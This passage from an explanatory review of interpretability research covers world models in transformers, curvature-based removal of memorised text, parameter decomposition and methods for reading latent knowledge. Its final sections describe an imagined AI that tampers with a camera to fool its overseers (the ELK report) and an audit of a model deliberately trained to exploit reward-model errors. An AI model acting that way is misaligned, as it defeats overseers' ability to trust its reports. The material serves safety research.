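A network doesn't always learn a map. In one of Noroozizadeh and colleagues' own experiments, large initial embeddings and a low learning rate produced a pure lookup table. Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, found more exceptions. They trained transformers with under 2 million parameters to memorise which node comes next in graphs of 60 nodes. All of them memorised the graph almost perfectly. The researchers then measured the rank correlation between how far apart two nodes were in the graph and how far apart they were in the network's last layer:

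| Graph | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 |
| Cycle | 0.04 |
| Three neighbours per node | 0.33 |
| Mostly local edges, with some random long-range ones | 0.63 |

Reddy and colleagues argue that a map appears only when the graph is irregular enough to give nodes different roles. Their result for the cycle is weaker than it looks, because its edges ran in one direction. The node just behind any other node therefore counted as 59 steps away, and even a perfect ring of embeddings would have scored about zero. But this objection doesn't apply to the chain, and they report the same overall pattern with edges in both directions. Some of the disagreement may come from how the map is measured. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found networks that placed neighbours far apart and nodes two steps away close together, an orderly arrangement that a simple comparison of distances would not detect.

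Facts about the world also involve different relations, such as a person's birthplace and occupation. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* trained a one-layer transformer on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Each subject's embedding became roughly a sum of vectors for all the answers about that subject, and the MLP layer selected the answer to the question being asked. To test this, the researchers froze the network, made up new facts and calculated the embeddings that would represent them. The MLP layer retrieved many of the new answers without further training, so it can't have been storing the old facts. When the embeddings were too small to hold everything, about 80% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject.

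This is the best evidence that a network can *use* facts in this form. The form also makes facts much easier to decode, since a single linear transformation can read one relation for every subject. But the facts were random, so there were no multi-step routes between subjects for a map of relationships to capture. In pretrained language models, the same researchers have shown only that probes can decode such facts.

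Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is unclear whether their result extends to ordinary text, because they used artificial symbols and fairly small networks. Language models do poorly on two-step questions, which suggests that any map they have is incomplete, since a good map should make such questions easy. A map could also make editing harder, because moving one node changes its relation to all the others.

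### Board positions in Othello

Games are useful for testing whether a network has learned a larger structure, because researchers know what the correct structure is. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares played, so a reader has to work out the discs' colours to know which moves are legal.

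In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue records of Othello games with legal moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, but non-linear ones were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, according to a summary of the results in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025). When the researchers changed the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed as well, so the model was using the information about the board to make its predictions.

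*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that Othello-GPT, which predicts moves for both players in turn, represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes were over 99% accurate from the middle layers onwards, and changing the activations along the probes' directions again changed the predicted moves. The first linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe works even on a one-layer version. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticised the earlier probing methods but reached a similar conclusion with seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5.

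The board exists only in the activations while the model reads a particular game, so it is not stored knowledge. The weights store how to update the board and find the legal moves, and this part looks much less like a compact theory of the game. In 2024, Lin and colleagues described Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics". One of their examples is a neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if A4 was just played and both B4 and C4 are occupied.

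Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by trying to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, in this case a flow chart of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They then switched off the neurons that the trees linked to one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern, compared with 8% of positions where the move was legal for another reason. The rules therefore affect the model's predictions, but something else in the network was usually enough to keep the move fairly probable.

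Othello-GPT has both a world model and a collection of heuristics, since it represents the whole board with the help of many local rules. A program written by a person would also check one line of discs at a time, but it would use the same routine for every square, whereas the network has separate neurons for particular squares. People can therefore read the board from the network with one simple method, but they may have to read hundreds of rules to learn how it plays.

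### Simulated games, places and dates

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Xinyu Zhang examined two learned simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Pong and Breakout. IRIS is a transformer, and DIAMOND is a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. Linear probes could read object positions and the score from both simulators' activations, and non-linear probes did only slightly better. That alone is unsurprising, since the positions and score are visible on the screen. But when Zhang shifted the activations along the probes' directions, the predicted game changed correspondingly, so both simulators seem to use this information.

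Places and dates are closer to the kind of fact a language model stores. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama 2's activations to predict the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of events. The probes worked well, which shows that this information can be decoded from the activations but not whether the model uses it. A probe can also do fairly well by identifying which country a city is in and predicting a point near the middle of that country. To rule this out, researchers have to test the probe on countries that were not in the probe's training data.

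### When a probe and a behavioural test disagree

A model can produce legal moves without any information about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A model that picks columns at random would make a legal move in over 99% of positions, because the columns are almost never full.

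They propose two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same situation, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, it should recognise continuations that are possible in only one of them. They applied these tests to transformers that had learned to give directions from taxi journeys in Manhattan. Almost every turn these models suggested was legal, and a linear probe could usually tell which intersection they had reached:

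| Routes used in training | Probe accuracy | Same situation treated alike | Different situations told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with altered distances | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random routes | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A perfect model would score 1 on both of the new tests. The last column is somewhat unfair to the models trained on shortest paths, since their training gave them little basis for predicting a turn that is legal but leads the wrong way. This doesn't explain their scores for treating the same situation alike, which the model trained on random routes did only half the time.

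Because of these weaknesses, the shortest-path model handled detours poorly. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, its success rate fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The model trained on random routes still succeeded 97% of the time when they replaced half of its turns. But when they reconstructed a street map from its directions, the map included streets that had impossible orientations or passed over other streets.

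The results of the probe and the behavioural test can both be correct for this model. Its activations contain its current location, but they can also contain traces of the route it took to get there. A probe learns to ignore those traces, but the model's later layers may respond to them. If they do, the model will give different directions from the same intersection, even though the probe identifies the intersection correctly every time.

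In Othello, the result depended on the training data. A model trained on randomly generated games did well on the new tests and could handle forced changes to its moves. A model trained on championship games did badly on both, although the two had scored about equally on the older tests. Random games include many positions that good players avoid, so a model may need that variety to learn the full structure of the game.

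### Testing whether a model builds on what it knows

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be, but Isaac Newton's laws could also answer new questions, such as how strongly the sun pulls on each of them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer had made the same advance. They trained it on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems until it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, which should follow Newton's law:

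$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that matched the transformer's predictions. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

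The test may be harder than it sounds, because a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the positions contain little information about one of the two masses. But this wouldn't explain why several of the formulas left out distance. The transformer had apparently learned to predict orbits without learning anything that made forces easy to work out.

The same study's results for Othello were less favourable than those from probes. Vafa and colleagues gave models small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves was no better than an untrained one at giving the same answer for the same board, and it was worse at telling different boards apart. When they trained Mamba models to reconstruct the board, the results often contained mistakes but still implied the right set of legal moves. They conclude that the models recover only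 enough of the board to determine the legal next moves.

This is compatible with the evidence from changing Othello-GPT's activations, which showed that the model uses the board to choose moves. A small amount of further training reveals what a network can most easily build on, which could be information about legal moves even if the network also represents the whole board. The studies also used different networks, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models rather than the methods. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that failing a behavioural test isn't enough to show that a model lacks a robust world model. Researchers would also need to examine the model's internals or show that the test brought out everything the model could do.

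A decisive test would apply both methods to the same network and check many consequences of a single change. Suppose a probe can read the positions of cities from a language model. Researchers could shift the representation of Lisbon to where Athens is, then ask which sea is nearest to Lisbon, how far it is from Cairo and whether it is east of Rome. None of these questions should have been used to train the probe. If the model relies on a map, these answers should all change together, while its answer about who wrote a famous poem set in Lisbon should stay the same. The results should be the same if the questions refer to Lisbon as "the capital of Portugal". If the answers didn't change, researchers could conclude that the model doesn't use the map the probe found only after repeating the test at other layers and letting the model reason before answering.

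## Whether memory can be separated from computation in the weights

A network's facts and procedures share the same weight matrices. If researchers could split those matrices into a part for storage and a part for computation, they could study each with methods that suit it, and developers could remove memorised text without making a model worse at reasoning. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* notes that Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book when given only the start of the first chapter heading. It also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who suspects that models might work better with less knowledge and wants to keep only what he calls the "cognitive core".

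### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, separate the two by measuring how sensitive a model is to small changes in its weights. A model's *loss* is a number that is higher the worse its predictions are. At the end of training, the loss is close to the bottom of a valley, so a small step of size $\varepsilon$ in a direction $d$ raises it by about

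$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, d^T H d$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The quantity $d^T H d$ is the *curvature* in that direction. A high value means that the loss rises steeply, and a value near zero means that the weights can move without much effect.

Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, because the model reproduces the example only if certain weights are almost exactly right. Averaged over a whole dataset, however, the loss is flatter in the directions used to memorise one example than in those used for many. Suppose there are 1,000 passages. One direction in the weights helps with grammar and has a curvature of 1 on every passage. Another helps reproduce one memorised passage and has a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on the rest. The average curvature is 1 for the grammar direction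 but only 0.1 for the other. Removing the flattest directions should therefore remove a lot of memorised text at once, even if nobody has a list of what the model memorised.

Curvature seems less useful for judging individual examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied image generators and measured curvature with respect to the input rather than the weights. When a model began to memorise, its curvature on training images began to differ from its curvature on new images, but curvature could not show how many copies of a particular image the model would produce.

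### Estimating the curvature with K-FAC

A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature, replaces the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. If $a$ is the vector that enters the weight matrix and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that comes out, these are averages over many tokens:

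$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^T], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^T]$$

Now add a small multiple of $u v^T$ to the weights. The output changes by an amount proportional to $(v \cdot a)\,u$, and the loss by an amount proportional to $(g \cdot u)(v \cdot a)$. The average square of this gives the curvature:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g \cdot u)^2 (v \cdot a)^2\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[(g \cdot u)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(v \cdot a)^2\big]$$

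The approximation treats the inputs and the gradients as independent. If $u$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and $v$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, the curvature is simply $\lambda\mu$. A direction is therefore flat if the inputs rarely point along $v$, or if the loss rarely depends on the output along $u$. (Squared gradients measure curvature only if the gradients are for tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, so Merullo and colleagues calculate them that way.)

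The weight matrix $W$ is a sum of such directions:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^T, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^T W v_j$$

The researchers rank the pairs by $\lambda_i \mu_j$, keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set every other $C_{ij}$ to zero. In OLMo-2 7B, they estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens, kept 60% of the total in two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The calculation needs no labelled data, but the researchers needed some examples of memorised text to choose which layers to edit.

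Even before any directions were removed, they responded differently to memorised text and other text. At the input to layer 22's MLP, the flattest half responded 23% more strongly to memorised text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. These are differences of degree, so both kinds of text evidently activate both parts of the matrix.

### What the edit removes

The clearest result comes from a vision model that Merullo and colleagues trained with random labels on 10% of its images. No rule predicts a random label, so the model could only memorise them. Before the edit, the model gave the random label for 81.6% of these images and the correct label for 10.5%. After the edit, those figures were 3.5% and 66.5%. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67% to 71.7%. The model must have already learned enough to classify most of the mislabelled images correctly,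 but the memorised labels had been overriding that knowledge.

In the language model, the effect depended on the task:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

These percentages overstate the model's ability on some of the reasoning tasks, because guessing on true-or-false questions still gets half right. But accuracy on Boolean expressions, such as "False or not (True) and False", rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, which a loss of ability can't explain.

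A fairer comparison uses the same trivia questions with and without the relevant Wikipedia article. Editing the model reduced its accuracy from 78.0% to 64.8% without the article, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% with it. The edited model could still understand the questions and find an answer in a text, so the larger drop reflects damage to what it had stored.

To test recitation, the researchers gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised training passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 48. It did so for 99.9% of passages before the edit and 3.4% after. For famous quotations, the figure fell to 16.1%. BalancedSubnet, an existing method that learns which weights to remove from a list of passages to forget, did nearly as well on passages like those on its list (6.0%), but the model could still complete 60% of the quotations. BalancedSubnet also tended to make the model replace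 memorised passages with nonsense such as "measure measure measure". After the curvature edit, the model's output was usually still readable. For example, it placed the Dursleys' home at "Privet Drive, London".

This is good evidence that a large amount of memorised text depends on the same flat part of the weights. The separation is far from clean, though, because the edited model could still recite the start of the US Constitution and its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. A simpler edit, which drops the weakest components of a matrix without measuring curvature, did about as well on the 7-billion-parameter model. Recitation fell to 3.0% for the training passages and 17.5% for the quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5. The simpler edit did worse on quotations in a smaller model and restored fewer correct labels in the vision model, so using curvature does seem to help.

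Some of the text is also recoverable. When Merullo and colleagues shifted where the prompt began and ended, the edited model reproduced 13.3 tokens of a memorised passage on average, up from 6.6. They don't claim to have erased the memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

### Why arithmetic fell with the facts

The edit harmed arithmetic more than factual recall, even though arithmetic is the usual example of a general procedure. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and correctly multiplied to get flocks of 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on counting objects fell from 62.4% to 39.6%, while accuracy on university-level computer science questions stayed at about 26%.

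One explanation is that the model had memorised many of the sums. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition relies partly on a memorised table, and Goodfire points out that people also rely on memorised multiplication tables. Another is that the model has a general procedure for addition that is so precise and specialised that the edit easily disrupts it. Llama 3.1 8B's single mechanism for adding numbers and days of the week fits this second explanation better. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which is right. One way to find out would be to check which sums the edited model gets wrong. If the edit removed memorised sums, the mistakes should be concentrated on sums that are rare in the training text, even when their numbers are no larger than those in common sums.

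Curvature can't show whether a direction in the weights stores something arbitrary or a general procedure, because it measures how much the model's predictions depend on that direction across ordinary text. It will be low for a general procedure that few passages need and high for a memorised fact that many passages need.

The results for facts fit this reading. Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few percentage points, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. The ranking of kinds of fact by frequency is approximate and comes from a related model. Hernandez and colleagues' linear maps also almost never matched GPT-J on chief executives. So the edit mostly separates what a model uses often from what it uses rarely. This overlaps with the difference between computation and memory, since most memorised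 passages are rarely needed. But researchers can't assume that everything left after the edit is an algorithm or that everything removed was a memory.

### Recall and reasoning by layer and head

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for the division among whole components instead of directions. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 30 recall prompts, such as "What is the capital of France?", and 30 reasoning prompts. Some of the reasoning prompts were puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which the model has to work out the grammar of a language such as Chickasaw from a few translated sentences. The researchers identified layers, attention heads and neurons that were more active for one kind of prompt, and then disabled them:

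| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components | −2% | −2% |

Each kind of damage mostly affected one ability, as we would expect if the two abilities used separate machinery. But with 30 prompts of each kind, a 15% drop is at most four or five questions. Grammar puzzles and questions about capitals also differ in many ways besides whether they need reasoning, so some of the "reasoning" components may just handle unfamiliar words or lists of examples.

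Fartale and colleagues' claim that early layers recall and later layers reason is weaker still. The layers they consistently classed as specialised for reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while those specialised for recall ranged from 3 to 25. They also report the same pattern in Llama 3 and Mistral but list both among the models they plan to test. The study is a reasonable first attempt, but it doesn't show that a transformer divides recall from reasoning by depth. Even if it did, most of the drops in ability are so small that much of what produces each ability must be elsewhere or shared.

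### Splitting the weights into removable pieces

*Parameter decomposition* is a more ambitious way to take the weights apart. It tries to express a network as a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which matter for any given input. An early version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), made each piece as large as the whole network, which took too much computation for anything but small examples. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) reduced the computation by using much smaller pieces, and removed them at random to check which ones the network needed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces the latest version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which also searches for the most damaging way to remove pieces.

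VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^T + \Delta$$

Each piece $U_c V_c^T$ is a rank-one matrix that multiplies $U_c$ by the dot product of the input with $V_c$. The matrix $\Delta$ is the part of the weights that the pieces don't capture, and training keeps it small.

A second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of every piece at every token, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by

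$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A piece with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength, depending on $r_c$. The network's predictions should stay nearly the same for every choice of the $r_c$, including those an adversary chooses to do the most damage. Further penalties keep the importances low and favour two pieces that each matter a quarter of the time over one that matters half the time.

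Unimportant pieces must be removable in *any combination* because the effects of important pieces can cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the score of "Paris" and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces together would miss them. Removing either one alone shifts the score by 5, so both matter.

VPD's requirement also prevents a decomposition from inventing a separate set of weights for every training passage and switching on only the right set each time. Such a decomposition would reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly while revealing nothing about how the network works. The requirement rules it out because the sets for other passages must be harmless when switched on, and made-up sets would interfere with one another.

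### What VPD found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and an average token needed 205 of them. When they allowed up to eight times as many pieces, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the extra features they were given, often by splitting one feature into several.

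Many pieces had recognisable roles, such as responding to opening brackets or to forms of the verb "to be". One example also shows that a small explanation can mislead. In "The princess lost her crown", six pieces were enough to predict "her" with a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.59 for the full model. Some of the six carried the information that a princess is female, and the others responded to the verb. But when an adversary chose which of the remaining pieces to remove, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set chosen to withstand such removals had 150 pieces, and the probability still fell to 0.44. The same problem could affect claims that a small set of components is enough to recall a fact, since few studies that make such claims test what happens when the other components are only partly removed.

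VPD has not fully passed this test. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. When the adversary had 20 steps to search for damaging removals, the model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure. With 320 steps they diverged by 40, compared with 67 when the researchers deleted all the weight matrices. Runs from different random starting points produced quite different pieces, with an average similarity of 0.28 on a scale where 1 means identical. VPD therefore provides a useful way to divide this network's weights, but probably not the only one.

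### Whether sparse pieces can capture millions of facts

Bushnaq and colleagues say VPD might make it possible to remove a model's knowledge of biology, but their main experiments are about pronouns, brackets and emoticons. They rewrote one piece so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, as in ":o". The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better. They chose emoticons because a few pieces were involved in little else. Claims about how VPD would handle stored facts therefore rest mostly on argument rather than experiments.

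Facts suit VPD well in one way, because an associative memory is already a sum of rank-one pieces, one for each fact. VPD requires only that a small number of pieces matter at any one token, so in principle there can be millions of pieces that each matter very rarely.

The overlap between facts causes more trouble. Suppose 10,000 unrelated facts each change the right answer's score by 0.001, half of them upwards and half downwards at random. The changes mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.1. An adversary who removes only the pieces that raise the score lowers it by about 5, which is enough to overturn an answer that was ahead by 1. Bushnaq and colleagues recognise this problem for any network that packs in more circuits than it has neurons. They require the adversary to find removals that do damage across many texts, rather than tailoring them to one. It is unknown whether this is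 enough for a dense store of facts.

Describing the weights with a separate piece for each fact could also take far more numbers than the weights themselves. The model has about 28 million parameters outside its embeddings, which could hold at most 2.8 million facts at 2 bits per parameter and 20 bits per fact. A piece of one of its MLP matrices consists of 3,840 numbers, so that many pieces would take nearly 11 billion numbers, almost 400 times as many as the weights. For the description to be shorter than the weights, facts would have to share pieces. Some shared pieces might have a clear meaning, such as "plays basketball". Others might group facts arbitrarily, in which case the objection of Nanda and colleagues would apply to them as much as it does to neurons.

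Rare facts might not get pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues count a piece as in use only if its average importance is above one in a million. A piece that mattered for one token in every ten million would fall below this threshold, and leaving it out would barely increase the training error. Rare facts could instead end up in the leftover matrix $\Delta$. Leaving out $\Delta$ raises the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.72, but the original model's loss took the last 18% of training to fall by that much.

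VPD is therefore more likely to isolate procedures and common categories than to list everything a model knows. This separation could still be useful if most of the rare facts really are in the remainder. Researchers could check by adding invented facts to a small model's training text, decomposing the model, and testing whether the pieces alone can reproduce those facts.

### Building the separation in

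Developers might do better to keep knowledge separate from computation from the start than to search for it afterwards. They could give the model an explicit lookup table. They could also train the model so that text containing certain knowledge changes only certain weights, which they can later remove.

The swappable MLPs of Garcia and colleagues are a small example of a separate memory, but they worked in a transformer with only one layer. A large model has many more places to store facts. If its other weights are free to learn, they can still memorise facts that come up often, even when a table already contains them.

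Knowledge is also hard to confine to one part of a network, because text about chemistry also teaches grammar, and chemical facts turn up in novels and news reports. Someone also has to decide where arithmetic belongs. A table could hold the sums of single digits, but the rest of the network would have to contain the procedure for carrying from one column to the next. Even a simple factual lookup needs some computation first, because the model has to map "the founder of Paisley Park Records" and "Prince" to the same entry.

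Ordinary training choices can also make memory and computation easier to separate. Merullo and colleagues trained several vision models that differed only in their *weight decay*, a setting that continually shrinks the weights. With higher weight decay, memorised images and other images generally differed more sharply in the directions they used. This result covers only random labels, but it suggests that how much a network mixes memory and computation depends partly on how people train it.

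The trivia results give some support to the idea of a cognitive core that gets its facts from outside. The original model did slightly better from memory than with the article, but the edited model did clearly better with the article. So a model that has lost some of its knowledge can make up for much of the loss by reading, at least when it is given the right article, but it can't recover lost arithmetic that way. Goodfire suggests removing the flat directions and then retraining the model on the few useful skills lost with them, which would mean deciding for each skill how much memorisation is worth keeping.

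## Whether what a model knows can be read without knowing how it is stored

Researchers may be able to read what a network retrieves from its memory even if they can't work out how the memory is stored. For facts, Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the lookup as a black box and studying the vectors it produces. Several tools now turn activations into labels, lists of features or plain English. People need these tools most when they don't already know the right answer, but that is also when it is hardest to tell whether a tool has reported what the model knows.

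### Two readers that give the same answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then chooses the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not predict the footage correctly. The paper's title names the problem of getting a model to report facts like this one.

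The obvious solution is to train a *reporter*, which takes the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the training answers for cases they fully understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. A *direct translator* answers from the predictor's own representation of the situation. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from watching the footage.

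| What happens | What the camera shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and sends the camera false footage | The diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only the first two kinds of case, and both reporters get all of those right. Training on more of these cases, however many, would not distinguish the reporters, and neither would testing on held-out ones. Including the third kind would make training favour the simulator, because people would label those cases "Yes".

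Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor already has a model of the scene. They don't predict that training will produce the simulator instead, but nothing in this training rules it out, and they want a method that works in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which produced the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This is even harder if the AI uses concepts that people lack.

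The problem is milder for ordinary facts. People can check the capital of France, and a reader that works for a hundred capitals will probably work for the next one. But a reader that reports what most people believe would pass the same test and still give wrong answers where most people are mistaken.

### Probes and directions for truth

A truth probe is the simplest kind of reader. It takes the activation vector $h$ for a statement and calculates the probability that the statement is true:

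$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to statements they have labelled true or false. Such a simple probe can do little computation of its own, so the information it uses is probably present in the activations. But the direction $w$ could represent "true", "widely believed" or "sounds like a textbook" if these coincide in the labelled statements.

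In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a truth direction without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, pairs each statement $x^+$ with its negation $x^-$ and looks for a probe that minimises

$$\big(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The first term penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to 1, and the second penalises one that assigns 0.5 to everything. A probe that assigns 0.9 to "The diamond is in the vault" and 0.1 to its negation has a loss of only 0.01.

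This keeps people's mistakes out of the training, but the probe can still find the simulator. Someone fooled by the camera would also give the statement a high probability and its negation a low one, so a direction for what that person believes fits the formula equally well. A probe that swaps true and false throughout also has the same loss, so researchers need another way to decide which end of the direction means "true".

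A fairer test of a truth probe is to make a model's outputs differ from what it knows. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues did this by fine-tuning "quirky" models to give wrong answers in certain contexts. Probes could usually still recover the right answers. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the right answers, so the result doesn't show how a probe would do on questions that people get wrong.

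More recent results are less encouraging. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions in the hope of answering hard ones. No technique reliably did well on all three challenges, which were designed to resemble realistic use, even when the two approaches were combined. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight, telling it which level applies, and then asking for the answer that an ideal evaluator would give. This depends on the model generalizing correctly to a level of oversight that nobody can provide, much as the earlier methods depend on it generalizing from easy questions to hard ones.

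### Facts a model encodes but does not state

Probes have also shown that models encode facts they fail to state. In the most extreme cases Gekhman and colleagues found, their probe ranked every right answer to a question above every wrong one, even though the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

These results are about recognising an answer, because the researchers showed the model each candidate and found that its activations differed between right and wrong ones. Similarly, a person who can't recall an actor's name may pick it from a list at once. A probe of this kind can therefore show which of several answers a model favours internally, but it can't supply an answer that nobody has proposed.

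Models also encode some information about their own mistakes. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) cites work from the same year in which a linear probe could predict whether a model's answer was correct, while the model's written confidence gave almost no information about it. A related study found that the direction for written confidence is almost unrelated to the direction for correctness.

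### Sparse autoencoders and rare concepts

With a probe, the researcher has to choose a property in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its own dictionary of features. It turns a vector $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

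In its standard form, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers then work out what each feature means from the texts that activate it most.

The objective is an average over the training sample, so it gives little weight to rare concepts. Suppose there is room for one more feature. Leaving out a common concept adds 0.1 to the error on one token in every thousand, which raises the average error by 0.0001. Leaving out a rare concept adds ten times as much to the error, but on only one token in ten million, which raises the average by 0.0000001. Training will therefore favor the common concept, even if an investigator is looking for the rare one.

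Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind in an audit reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit errors in the *reward model*, the system that scores responses during training. The audited model had learned about these errors from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the documents said that reward models prefer it.

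Automated auditors using a sparse autoencoder trained on general text found a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, the idea that explained all the odd habits. In an earlier study, auditors had succeeded with an autoencoder whose training sample included the invented documents. So the tool was least needed in the case where it worked, because its makers already had the documents that revealed the concept.

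### Asking a second model

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to study. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the second layer, they add a vector $v$ from the model under study to the oracle's own vector $h$ at each placeholder:

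$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

This keeps the direction of $v$ but gives it the same length as $h$, so the oracle can take in vectors of very different sizes.

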